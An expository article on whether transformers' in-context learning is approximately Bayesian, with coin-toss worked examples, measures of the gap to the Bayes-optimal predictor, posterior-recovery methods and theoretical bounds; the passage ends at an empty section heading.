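# Does "approximately Bayesian" explain how finite trained transformers learn in context?

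## The Bayes-optimal predictor and why trained transformers fall short of it

During in-context learning, a trained neural network adapts to a task from examples in its input, while its parameters stay fixed. One influential account treats this adaptation as Bayesian inference, with the network's predictions coming close to those obtained by applying Bayes' rule (the formula for updating probabilities with evidence) to the distribution of its training data. Real networks do not match that ideal exactly, and researchers disagree about whether the ideal or the shortfall better explains their behaviour.

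A transformer, the design behind most current language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in simple experiments, the outcomes of coin tosses) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its attention layers compute weighted averages over positions in the sequence, and its feed-forward layers transform the result at each position. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that govern these computations, to give more probability to the tokens that actually come next. It does this by reducing the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that occurred. In bits, the loss is 1 for a token given probability one half and 2 for a token given probability one quarter.

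All of that learning changes the weights, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) calls it in-weights learning. In-context learning happens afterwards, within a single input. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a prompt for GPT-3, an early large language model. The prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody trained it to complete lists of names and nationalities.

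### Prediction with a hidden task

Suppose an experimenter generates each training sequence in two steps. She draws hidden parameters θ, called the latent task, from a prior distribution p(θ), and then generates the tokens from θ. In a coin experiment, θ is the coin's bias and the tokens are heads and tails. The network receives the tokens but not θ.

Write h for the tokens so far. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, which gives each latent task a probability in the light of h (the sign ∝ means "is proportional to"):

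p(θ | h) ∝ p(θ) × p(h | θ)

To predict the next token x, one averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighting each by its posterior probability:

p(x | h) = Σ p(θ | h) × p(x | θ, h), with the sum over θ

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. It is also the Bayes-optimal predictor under log loss, which means that no predictor with access to the same tokens has a lower expected loss on sequences from this prior. The proof is short. Let q(x | h) be the probability that some other predictor, such as a transformer, gives to x. Across all the sequences that begin with h, the next token has distribution p(x | h), so the expected loss of q is

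−Σ p(x | h) log q(x | h) = −Σ p(x | h) log p(x | h) + Σ p(x | h) log [p(x | h) / q(x | h)]

with the sums over x. The first term on the right does not contain q, so no amount of training changes it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which is never negative and equals zero only when q and p agree on every token. Averaged over histories, it is the gap to Bayes, the extra loss that a trained model incurs compared with the optimum.

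Training towards this target doesn't require computing a posterior or revealing θ, because averaging the loss over many sampled sequences also averages over the tasks. The average weights each history by how often it occurs, so the loss doesn't constrain the network's output on histories that never occur in training.

### One coin, two priors

Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in four tosses, and its bias (its probability of heads) is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal prior probability. A coin of bias 0.8 produces that sequence with probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024, and a coin of bias 0.2 with probability 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064. The posterior probability of the 0.8 coin is therefore 0.1024 / 0.1088, or about 0.941. The predicted probability of another head is 0.941 × 0.8 + 0.059 × 0.2 = 0.765.

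Suppose instead that the bias could be anything between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior. Averaging then gives a predicted probability of heads equal to the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. Three heads in four tosses give 4/6, or 0.667. Both forecasts are exactly Bayesian, and they differ only because their priors differ.

| Tosses seen | Forecast of heads, biases 0.2 or 0.8 | Forecast of heads, uniform prior |
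|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 0.680 | 0.667 |
| 2 heads, 2 tails | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 heads, 1 tail | 0.765 | 0.667 |
| 60 heads, 40 tails | 0.800 | 0.598 |

The two priors correspond to two reference predictors that recur in research on this subject. Suppose the experimenter draws two coin biases from the uniform distribution, gets 0.2 and 0.8, and makes every training sequence with one of those two coins. The memorizing predictor has a prior that covers only the tasks seen in training, here the two coins. The generalizing predictor's prior is the distribution from which those tasks were drawn, here the uniform one. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) defines both predictors this way for coloured balls in urns, linear regression and Markov chains (sequences in which each token depends on the one before).

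Only the memorizing predictor minimizes the loss on the training distribution. But it does badly on a new coin with a bias near 0.6, as the last row of the table shows, while the generalizing predictor does well. So a network that behaves like the generalizing predictor after training on two coins is further from the optimum of its training objective but more useful on new coins. "Close to Bayes" therefore has no definite meaning without a stated prior.

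### Where the account came from

Ortega, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind made the argument in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) for networks that update a memory at each step. They described the result of training as amortized inference, in which one network learns to map data directly to a prediction instead of computing a new posterior for each sequence. In their coin example, a small recurrent network trained on ten-toss sequences developed memory states that closely resembled the grid of possible head and tail counts. They wrote that such systems behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model.

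Xie and colleagues applied the idea to language models, and the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them as the first to interpret in-context learning through Bayesian inference. In their setting, each training document has a hidden "concept", such as the format of a short biography, and a prompt works when the model can infer the concept its examples share. They proved that the model's most probable answer becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, if the prompt's concept is distinct enough from the others. The theorem assumes the model fits its training distribution exactly. In their experiments, larger models learned better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss, a difference the theory does not cover.

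*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) used the same derivation to build a statistical tool. The researchers sampled artificial datasets from a chosen prior and trained a transformer to predict held-out labels. For Gaussian processes, a family of priors over smooth curves whose posterior can be computed exactly, the transformer's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. But their proof that the transformer recovers the posterior prediction exactly assumes that some setting of the network's weights can produce it.

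### Three idealizations

That condition is one of three that Aswadi and colleagues list: sufficient capacity, infinite data and perfect optimization. Every real network violates them to some degree.

Capacity is the range of functions that a network can compute under some setting of its weights. If the Bayesian prediction lies outside that range, further training cannot reach it. For example, in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained a transformer that receives no information about token positions on tosses of coins with biases from 0.01 to 0.99, and then gave it inputs that contained only heads. The Bayesian probability of another head rises with each toss, but the network's prediction stayed the same however many heads the input contained. This is because attention takes weighted averages, and the average of identical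 items does not depend on how many there are.

With a finite number of training sequences, the average loss only estimates the expected loss, and a network can fit accidents of the sample. Many experiments avoid this by generating fresh sequences at every training step, as Aswadi and colleagues do. They instead limit the number of latent tasks, which changes the optimum itself from the generalizing predictor to the memorizing one. Training data can also leave some inputs poorly covered. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter found that as inputs became less likely under the prior, their transformer drifted away from the exact posterior and fell back on something like copying the nearest example. The posterior is well defined for any input of non-zero probability, but training may never produce anything similar to that input. Xie and colleagues point out that ordinary few-shot prompts are improbable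 text; for example, few documents follow the word "German" with "Mahatma Gandhi". So the prompts that made in-context learning famous come from a region where training constrains the network only weakly.

Even when a network could represent the Bayesian predictor, optimization may not find it. Training adjusts the weights in a finite number of small steps, which may end before reaching that predictor or lead to a different one. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter trained transformers for different lengths of time on a mixture of sine curves and sloped lines. Longer training brought the predictions closer to the posterior, with diminishing returns.

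It can be hard to tell which idealization has failed. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) closed most of the gap to Bayes on their harder sequences when they moved from two-layer to eight-layer transformers. But the larger models also trained on more sequences and with a different schedule, so the comparison does not separate the effect of capacity from that of training.

A forecast can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still be bad. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter give the example of a fair coin and a prior that allows only biases of 0.3 and 0.6. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the posterior odds favour 0.6 by nearly 800 to 1, so the exact Bayesian forecast for heads is almost 0.6. More data tends to push the forecast even closer to 0.6, although the true probability is 0.5. A transformer that made the same error would be a very good approximation to the Bayesian predictor.

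### What "approximately Bayesian" can mean

Writers use the phrase for at least three claims of different strength.

In its most modest sense, "approximately Bayesian" means that the model's predictions are close to those of the Bayes-optimal predictor for a stated prior. We can check this with a numerical measure of distance wherever the optimal predictions can be computed. This closeness does not explain why the remaining gap exists or why it has the shape it does.

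A more ambitious claim is that a stated limit explains the model's deviations from the Bayes-optimal predictor. The model might be the best predictor possible under some bound on computation, data or complexity, as in resource-rational accounts, or its errors might follow from a known restriction, such as an inability to count identical tokens. In either case, the Bayesian ideal and the limit together explain the behaviour. If the limit alone explains nearly all of it, calling the model approximately Bayesian adds little.

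The third claim is that the network internally carries out an approximate inference algorithm, perhaps with internal quantities that track a posterior. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) argue for something like this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They report that trained and Bayes-optimal agents behave alike and have a similar computational structure, in the sense that one can approximately simulate the other. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares several network designs to find the "inference primitives" that let some of them succeed.

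Close predictions do not establish this third claim. In the coin example, a program can match Bayes exactly under the uniform prior with two counts and a division, without representing any possible bias. Different posteriors can also produce the same prediction. After two heads and two tails, both priors give a forecast of 0.5, but one posterior is split between 0.2 and 0.8 while the other peaks at 0.5. Aswadi and colleagues make this objection to studies that compare only predictions. Feder and Urbanke concede the general point about their own results: "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation."

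### Four tests of explanatory weight

Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued for years over similar claims about the brain, and their disputes suggest questions to ask about the evidence on transformers.

*The Bayesian boom* summarizes a critique by Bowers and Davis, who hold that Bayesian models of cognition are often unfalsifiable because modellers are free to choose the priors, likelihoods and utilities. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* makes the same complaint about priors that modellers adjust after seeing the data. This complaint applies less to synthetic experiments on transformers, because the experimenter chooses the prior before training and can compute the ideal prediction without looking at the network. It does apply to a language model trained on web text, because nobody can write the prior down.

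A result that fits the Bayesian prediction may also fit rival accounts. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on tokens that each encode a pair of values generated by separate random processes. They then changed the rules of one or both processes partway through a sequence. Bayes' rule implies that two changes add twice as much extra loss as one. The predicted figure was 0.345 bits, and the transformer's was 0.350. But as they note, any predictor that treats the two processes separately and symmetrically would show the same doubling. The result supports the claim that the network keeps the processes apart, but it doesn't particularly favor Bayes over other rules that do so.

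The main alternative to the Bayesian view of transformers is what *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) calls the algorithmic view, in which the network runs a procedure such as least squares or ridge regression on its context. A linear regression task with Gaussian weights and Gaussian noise cannot distinguish the two views, because suitably tuned ridge regression gives exactly the Bayesian posterior mean. In research on human confidence, *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* recommends fitting both Bayesian and non-Bayesian models to the same behaviour, after a study in which the Bayesian models performed relatively poorly.

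A limit better explains a transformer's deviations from the Bayes-optimal predictor if the deviations are derived from the limit than if the limit is fitted to the results. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* describes how a theory of optimality survives contrary evidence when someone adds a trade-off after the fact that makes the suboptimal behaviour optimal again. In Müller, Hollmann and Hutter's work, the network's failure to count identical tosses follows from the arithmetic of attention, which other researchers had already analysed. Their eight best models also overestimated the height of sine waves on a slope, all in much the same way. Müller and colleagues suggest that a bias in the architecture is the cause but don't derive the error from it, so the suggestion may well be right but doesn't yet explain the discrepancy. A limit with a free parameter falls somewhere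 between these two cases, and it is a stronger explanation if the fitted parameter also predicts results that weren't used to fit it.

Interventions can test the Bayesian account. If a network learns its prior from the training data, training a second network on the other prior in the coin example should change the forecast after three heads in four tosses from 0.765 to 0.667. Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on each prior, and each closely followed its own Bayesian predictor. Experimenters can also change a network's internal activity. If some pattern of activity stores the count of heads, raising that count by one should shift the forecast by the amount Bayes' rule gives for one more head. Such an experiment can provide direct evidence on whether the network uses the claimed inference algorithm, which comparing outputs cannot settle.

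## Measuring the distance from Bayes

Researchers measure the distance between a network's predictions and the Bayesian ones in several ways, and the same network can look almost perfect on one measure and clearly deficient on another.

### The gap in bits

Log loss gives the most direct measure. Let h be the first t tokens of a test sequence, x the token that comes next, p the Bayes-optimal forecast and q the transformer's. The gap to Bayes after t tokens is

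gap(t) = E[log₂ p(x | h) − log₂ q(x | h)]

where E is the average over test sequences. Feder and Urbanke run both predictors on the same sequences and subtract the losses within each sequence before averaging, which removes much of the noise that the two share. If the test tasks come from the training prior, this is the expected KL divergence derived earlier, which cannot be negative.

On other tasks the gap can be negative. Suppose a coin of bias 0.6 has landed heads 60 times in 100 tosses. The Bayesian predictor that allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.8 gives heads a probability of 0.80, for an expected loss of 1.12 bits on the next toss. A network that gave heads a probability of 0.60 would have an expected loss of 0.97 bits, so its gap would be −0.15 bits, although the two forecasts are far apart. An average gap near zero over such tasks may therefore mean that the network agrees with the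 Bayesian predictor, or that it does better on some tasks and worse on others.

It is also hard to say what counts as a small gap. Feder and Urbanke compared the exact Bayesian predictors for their two-point and uniform priors on coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the total loss was 2.290 bits lower with the two-point prior, or about 0.009 bits per toss. A network with an average gap of 0.01 bits per toss could therefore have learned the wrong prior.

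One remedy is to measure other computed predictors on the same scale. In one of Feder and Urbanke's experiments, each token encoded a pair of values, and the code changed with every sequence. Each predictor's excess loss was its loss above that of a predictor that knew the source exactly. After 1,024 tokens, the excess loss was 0.038 bits for the Bayes-optimal predictor and 0.143 and 0.134 bits for two small transformers. The gap of about 0.1 bits between the transformers and the Bayes-optimal predictor is hard to interpret by itself, but a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs had an excess loss of 0.124 bits, so the small transformers had gained nothing measurable from the hidden pair structure.

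### Measures that use part of the forecast

In regression experiments the network often outputs a single number instead of a distribution. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, gave transformers sequences of inputs x and targets y = w·x + noise, where the latent task w is a list of D coefficients. They measured the squared prediction difference

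Δ = E[(1/KD) Σ (fₖ − ŷₖ)²], with the sum over the K examples in a sequence

Here fₖ is the transformer's prediction for the k-th target, and ŷₖ is the mean of the Bayesian forecast. When the test tasks come from the prior used to compute ŷ, Δ is the transformer's squared error minus the Bayesian predictor's, all divided by D.

The squared difference between mean predictions ignores uncertainty. Aswadi and colleagues illustrate this with a regression that has two unknown coefficients and one observation, y = 1 at x = (1, 1), so the coefficients should add up to about 1. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior has a single peak at (0.5, 0.5). A "spike-and-slab" prior gives extra probability to coefficients at or near zero, so its posterior favours pairs in which one coefficient is near 1 and the other is near 0. Its mean is also (0.5, 0.5). At a new input of (1, −1), both posteriors therefore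 give a mean prediction of zero, and the squared difference is zero, even though the Gaussian forecast has one peak and the spike-and-slab forecast has two, one on each side of zero.

A KL divergence between the full forecasts would separate these two cases. For coins and urns, though, it can't distinguish posteriors that have the same mean but different shapes, because the forecast of the next token depends only on the posterior mean of the task.

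*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* uses an even narrower measure, the mean absolute difference between the entropy of the network's forecast and the entropy of the Bayesian one. Entropy measures how uncertain a forecast is, but not which outcome it favours. In the coin example, a network that swapped the probabilities of heads and tails would forecast 0.235 for heads instead of the Bayesian 0.765. The two forecasts have the same entropy, so the entropy error would be zero even though the gap would be 0.90 bits.

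### Position between two reference predictors

A researcher who measures a network's distance from only one Bayesian forecast could attribute the wrong prior to the network. Suppose that after three heads in four tosses a network forecasts heads with probability 0.70. The Bayesian forecast is 0.765 if the coin's bias must be 0.2 or 0.8, and 0.667 under a uniform prior. The network's forecast is only 0.015 bits from the first, but the uniform-prior forecast is itself only 0.033 bits from the first. The network is much nearer to the uniform-prior forecast, at 0.004 bits.

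Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, deal with this problem by measuring where a network falls between the memorizing predictor M and the generalizing predictor G. With q for the network's predictions, their relative distance is

d_rel = (r + 1)/2, where r = [d(q, G) − d(q, M)] / d(G, M)

The distance d is either the Euclidean distance or the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. A network scores 0 if it is identical to G and 1 if it is identical to M. The table lists scores for possible forecasts after three heads in four tosses, using the absolute difference between probabilities as d.

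| Network's forecast of heads | Bits from M (0.765) | Bits from G (0.667) | d_rel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.765 | 0 | 0.036 | 1 |
| 0.700 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.34 |
| 0.667 | 0.033 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.100 | 1.789 | 1.347 | 0 |

The last row shows the weakness of the measure. A forecast of 0.10 is far from both references, yet it gets the same score as a perfect generalizing predictor, because d_rel depends only on how much nearer the network is to one reference than to the other. Wurgaft and colleagues also report the absolute distances, which are needed to show that either reference describes the network.

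The score also becomes unstable where the references agree, because d(G, M) is in the denominator. After two heads and two tails, both coin predictors forecast 0.5, so d_rel is undefined. A similar problem arises as the number of training tasks grows, because the memorizing prior approaches the generalizing one. Aswadi and colleagues found it harder to tell which of the two a network had learned at high task diversity.

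### The number of examples needed

One can also ask how much more data the network needs. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, define N(ε) as the smallest number of examples after which a predictor's expected error is at most ε. Their performance ratio is

R(ε) = N(ε) for the transformer / N(ε) for the Bayes-optimal predictor

A ratio of 1.5, which is roughly what they report for demanding targets, means that the transformer needs half as many examples again.

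The ratio of the number of examples a network needs to the number the Bayesian predictor needs to reach the same loss is easy to interpret, but it can make a tiny gap look large. For a coin of unknown bias with a uniform prior, the Bayesian predictor's loss after n tosses is roughly 0.72/n bits higher than the loss of a predictor that knows the bias. Suppose a network always loses 0.001 bits more than the Bayesian predictor. To come within 0.01 bits of the known-bias loss, the Bayesian predictor needs about 72 tosses and the network about 80, a ratio of 1.1. To come within 0.002 bits, they need about 361 and 721, a ratio of 2. The ratio grows without limit as the target approaches 0.001 bits, which the network never reaches, although the gap between the network and the Bayesian predictor stays the same. So a rising ratio doesn't by itself show that a network uses later examples less well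 than earlier ones.

Joo and Klabjan set the target error ε separately for each setting, because a given error is easier to reach when the data contain little noise. They rank the errors that the transformer achieved in each setting, use the same quantile everywhere as the target, and average the ratios. This keeps the ratio finite, but it leaves out any error that the Bayesian predictor reaches and the transformer never does.

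### Recovering the network's beliefs about the task

None of these measures compares posteriors over the latent task. A trained transformer outputs only forecasts of tokens, so Aswadi and colleagues recover its implied posterior by a method called predictive Monte Carlo, which Fortini and Petrone introduced in statistics:

1. Start with a prompt, which may be empty. Draw the next token at random from the network's own forecast, append it to the sequence, and continue until the network has generated N tokens. The result is one rollout.
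2. Estimate the latent task from the completed sequence, including the prompt. For a coin, the estimate is the fraction of heads.
3. Repeat both steps R times with new random draws. The R estimates approximate the network's posterior, or its prior if the prompt was empty.

The two coin priors show why this works. After two heads and two tails, both predictors forecast 0.5, but their rollouts differ. If the first generated toss is heads, the predictor that allows only 0.2 and 0.8 raises its forecast to 0.68, while the uniform-prior predictor raises its forecast to 0.57. As a rollout continues, the two-point predictor's forecast settles near 0.2 or 0.8. Across all rollouts, its final fraction of heads is near 0.2 half the time and near 0.8 the other half. Under the uniform prior, the final fractions form a broad hump centred on 0.5.

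The justification is a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. An infinite sequence of exchangeable data, whose joint probability doesn't depend on order, behaves as if someone had drawn a latent task from a prior and then generated each token independently from it. In the coin case, the long-run fraction of heads is the latent bias. A related theorem by Diaconis and Freedman covers Markov chains.

Aswadi and colleagues first tried the method on a transformer trained with the uniform coin prior. They gave it 5 heads and 27 tails and generated 1,000 rollouts of 450 tosses each. The resulting histogram closely followed the exact posterior, and rollouts from an empty prompt reproduced the uniform prior.

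In networks trained on only a few tasks, rollouts from an empty prompt matched the memorizing prior for every family.

| Family | Latent task | Training tasks | Prompts from a training task | Prompts from a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | Proportions of 12 colours | 8 | Match the memorizing posterior | Similar match |
| Linear regression | 8 coefficients | 8 | Match the memorizing posterior | Match neither posterior |
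| Markov chains | 10 × 10 table of transition probabilities | 4 | Match the memorizing posterior, less closely | Similar result |

To put numbers on such comparisons, they draw U and U′ from the network's recovered posterior, draw V and V′ from a reference posterior, and compute the squared energy distance

2E‖U − V‖ − E‖U − U′‖ − E‖V − V′‖

which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. They also use the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both sets of samples onto random directions and averages the distance between the sorted values. Both distances are in the units of the task's parameters, which can bear little relation to loss. Forecasting 0.51 for a coin of bias 0.50 costs 0.0003 bits per toss, while forecasting 0.001 for a coin of bias 0.011 costs 0.024 bits, about eighty times as much for the same difference in bias.

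As the number of training tasks grew, the recovered posterior moved from the memorizing posterior towards the generalizing one in all three families. With an intermediate number of tasks, it came close to the generalizing posterior early in training and moved towards the memorizing one later. Earlier studies had reported both patterns from predictions alone. For urns, the energy distance on 16-ball prompts showed the change with task number, but the KL measure on the same prompts didn't. Aswadi and colleagues relate this to the short prompts, because the network's predictions stay closer to the memorizing predictor early in a sequence. Each network came from a single training run, so the experiments don't show how much these results vary between runs.

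The looser match for Markov chains may partly reflect the method. Aswadi and colleagues mention the large number of parameters to recover, the small size of the network, and a factor for the starting state that their reference posteriors omit. Their estimator probably also contributes. A rollout of 400 steps visits each of the ten states about 40 times, and for each state the estimator adds one artificial observation of every possible next state. These ten extra observations pull the estimate about a fifth of the way towards equal probabilities, and would do so even if the network were exactly Bayesian.

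On the unfamiliar regression prompts, the method's samples match neither reference posterior. Aswadi and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may depart from both references on these prompts, or the method may be invalid there, in which case its samples don't represent any posterior. They write, "We do not know which explanation is operative."

The theorems apply to exact Bayesian predictors, and a trained network only approximates one. For the method to be valid, the network's forecasts must converge as a rollout gets longer, and its generated data must become exchangeable, at least in the limit. The martingale property, which requires that the expected next forecast equal the current one, is sufficient for this but not necessary. *TabMGP* (2025), a paper on martingale posteriors for a transformer that predicts tabular data, notes that any forecasting rule with a well-defined limit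 induces a posterior, even if the rule violates the martingale property. Aswadi and colleagues did not check these conditions for their networks and know of no practical way to do so.

They argue that when the samples match a known posterior, the match is enough reason to trust the output. That is reasonable, but it makes the method most reliable where the answer is already known and hardest to interpret where the network does something new.

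Predictive Monte Carlo also can't show how a network computes its forecasts, because it uses only generated tokens. For example, the simple counting program described earlier would yield the correct posterior for the uniform prior.

### Errors that averages conceal

The gap in bits, like the training loss, weights each prompt by how often it occurs. Suppose a network trained on coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8 is given a prompt with exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses, and it assigns heads a probability of 0.99 where the Bayesian predictor assigns 0.5. The gap on that prompt is 2.3 bits. But the training coins produce 50 heads in 100 tosses with a probability of about 1.6 in 100 billion, so the error adds less than a ten-billionth of a bit to the average. A fair coin produces that count about 8% of the time. So a network can be extremely close to Bayes on its training distribution and badly wrong on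 inputs that its users consider ordinary.

Statisticians face the same problem in simulation-based inference, where they train a network to turn a simulator's output into a posterior over the simulator's parameters. A standard check draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data from it, and finds the parameter's rank among samples from the network's posterior. Over many repetitions, the ranks should be uniform. *GenSBI* (2026), which describes a software library for such inference, explains that passing this check on average can't guarantee a correct posterior for any particular observation. Even a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior can pass. The equivalent for the two coins is a constant forecast of 0.5, which is right on average but whose log loss eventually exceeds the Bayesian forecast's by 0.28 bits per toss.

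*Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) points out that calibration errors can also cancel in checks that pool many observations. KL divergences can't cancel, because they are never negative, but averaging can still hide them when they occur only on rare prompts.

A local test checks an estimated posterior at one observation at a time. *L-C2ST* (2023) calls the estimate locally consistent at an observation if it equals the true posterior there, and tests this with a classifier trained to distinguish samples from the two. According to *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, such tests need additional simulated data. Researchers who can compute the Bayesian forecast exactly have an easier task, since they can measure the divergence from it at any prompt and report the worst cases alongside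 the mean.

Raventós et al. and Aswadi et al. both test their networks on new tasks as well as training tasks. The new tasks give more weight to prompts that are rare in training, but the result is still an average, only over a different distribution.

### The choice of reference prior

Each of these distances depends on a choice of prior. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on many regression tasks moved away from the memorizing predictor and towards ridge regression, the generalizing predictor in their experiment. They called this non-Bayesian because the memorizing predictor is the optimum for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues object that ridge regression is Bayes-optimal for the distribution from which those tasks came, and that the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. Both views are consistent with the same measurements,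 since the transformers' predictions are far from one reference predictor and close to the other.

Wurgaft and colleagues are right that "Bayesian" needs a stated prior, but being free to choose that prior raises the same problem that came up in the dispute over Bayesian models of the brain. By de Finetti's theorem, any predictor that treats an endless series of tosses as exchangeable is exactly Bayesian for some prior. If a researcher may pick the prior after seeing the predictions, "Bayesian" means little more than that the predictor ignores the order of the tosses.

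Tests of the martingale property need no reference predictor, because they check whether a network's forecasts are consistent with one another. But they can't detect a wrong prior. A network trained only on coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8 that had learned a uniform prior over all biases would pass such a test, yet after 60 heads in 100 tosses it would forecast heads with probability 0.598 instead of 0.800.

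## What theory proves about finite models

The log-loss derivation identifies the predictor that training would reach with no limits on the network, the data or the optimization. A theorem about an actual network has to bound how far the network is from that predictor when such limits exist. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) prove such a bound for a simplified transformer in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*.

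### Splitting the error in two

The setting is regression. For each training prompt, a function f is drawn from a prior and used to generate examples, each with an input x and an output y = f(x) + noise. Given k examples and a new input, the model predicts the value of f at that input, and the loss is the squared error.

Suppose that, given the prompt, the posterior for this value has mean μ and variance v. A prediction M then has an expected squared error of (M − μ)² + v. Averaging over prompts of every length up to p gives

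risk = Bayes gap + posterior variance

Under squared loss, the Bayes gap is the average of (M − μ)², where M is the model's forecast and μ is the posterior mean. If the target is the bias of the coin that landed heads three times in four tosses, a uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 0.667 and a posterior variance of 0.032. A forecast of 0.70 adds 0.001 to the risk. A better model could remove that 0.001 but could not reduce the 0.032 without more tosses.

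This identity holds for every bounded predictor, even one that ignores the examples, so it can't show that a network is Bayesian. Any difference between the network's predictions and the Bayes-optimal ones counts towards the gap. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, uses a log-loss version and treats sensitivity to the order of examples as part of the gap, among the "algorithmic deviations from this ideal". No order effect, however large, could therefore contradict the identity. The theory's substantive claim is the limit it places on the gap.

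### The bound on the Bayes gap

Wakayama and Suzuki's network turns each example into m non-negative features that add up to 1. It averages the features over all the examples, and a second network computes the prediction from that average and the new input. They call this uniform attention because every example gets the same weight, whereas an ordinary transformer computes the weights from the content of the prompt. The order of the examples cannot affect the output, which suits the problem because the Bayesian prediction from independent examples does not depend on their order either.

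After training on N prompts of p examples each, the expected Bayes gap is at most

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of coordinates in one example, counting the output, so a single numerical input gives d = 2. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, describes how smoothly the Bayesian prediction depends on the prompt: moving one of k examples by a small distance δ may change the prediction by at most a multiple of δ^α/k.

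The term m^(−2α/d) is the error that would remain even with the best network with m features. The term m/(pN) is the error from fitting those features to a finite number of examples. It grows with m because a more flexible network can fit more chance patterns in the sample. Each prompt has its own function, so N is also the number of training tasks, and longer prompts cannot reduce the term 1/N.

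The table gives the terms for α = 1, p = 100 and N = 10,000, at the value of m that minimizes their sum.

| | d = 2 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Best m | 1,000 | about 35,000 |
| m^(−2/d) | 0.0010 | 0.351 |
| m/(pN) | 0.0010 | 0.035 |
| 1/N | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Sum | 0.002 | 0.39 |

The sums leave out the constants, so neither is an estimate of a real network's gap, and only the contrast between them is informative. That contrast is large, and more data does little to reduce it. Halving the first two terms takes four times as many examples when d = 2, but 2,048 times as many when d = 20.

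The theorem drops two of the three idealizations described earlier, unlimited capacity and infinite data, but keeps perfect optimization. It assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the average loss on the training prompts, which nobody can guarantee for a real network. It also requires bounded inputs and functions, and examples that are independent once the function is fixed. This last condition rules out ordinary text. The theorem doesn't cover standard attention, whose weights depend on the whole prompt in a way that breaks the proof.

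To see whether the pattern extends further, Wakayama and Suzuki trained a 12-layer transformer with ordinary attention on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression tasks with five inputs. The Bayes gap generally fell as N or p increased. A curve of the form a + b(pN)^(−β) + c/N accounted for 91% of the variation in the measured gaps, compared with 3% for a curve in N alone and 2% for a curve in p alone. Wakayama and Suzuki took the form of the curve from the theorem but fitted β to the data. With α = 1 and d = 6, the theorem's exponent would be 1/4. The experiment therefore supports the joint dependence on p and N, which is all they claim, but doesn't test the rate.

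### What an upper bound leaves open

An upper bound on the average error doesn't determine how the error is distributed across prompts. A Bayes gap of 0.01 in mean squared error could come from a network that is off by 0.1 on every prompt, or from one that is exactly right on 99% of prompts and off by 1 on the rest. An upper bound of 0.01 is consistent with both, and with a network that has no gap.

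The uniform-attention network is an example. Because it averages, it gives the same output for one example as for ten identical copies of it, which is the counting failure that Müller, Hollmann and Hutter found with coins. If the noise is continuous, exact repeats almost never occur, so a failure confined to them would not change the average gap. The bound does not predict this error, even though the error follows directly from the averaging.

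A small gap can also be a large share of the error. In a harder experiment, Wakayama and Suzuki mixed three families of regression functions. At the lowest noise level, the transformer's mean squared error after one example was 19.15, 6% higher than the Bayes-optimal predictor's 18.03. After five examples it was 0.156, 43% higher than the Bayes-optimal 0.109. By then the wrong families had a combined posterior probability of only 0.001, so most of the uncertainty that both predictors shared at the start was gone.

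Wakayama and Suzuki also examine what happens when the inputs at test time come from a different distribution, while the functions and the noise stay the same. They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance W between the two distributions of prompts, which is the smallest average distance that prompts would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The Bayes gap then changes by at most

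2(B + B′)(L + Λ)W

averaged over prompt lengths. B and B′ are the largest values that the network and the true functions can take, while L and Λ limit how sharply the Bayesian prediction and the network's prediction respond to changes in the prompt. A network that responds less sharply therefore has a better guarantee.

They summarize this as a gap that grows in proportion to the shift, but the theorem only bounds how much the gap can change in either direction, so the gap could also shrink or stay the same. The gap can never exceed (B + B′)², so the bound adds no information once (L + Λ)W reaches half of B + B′. Like the main bound, this one doesn't identify the prompts on which the network will go wrong.

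### When even approximation is intractable

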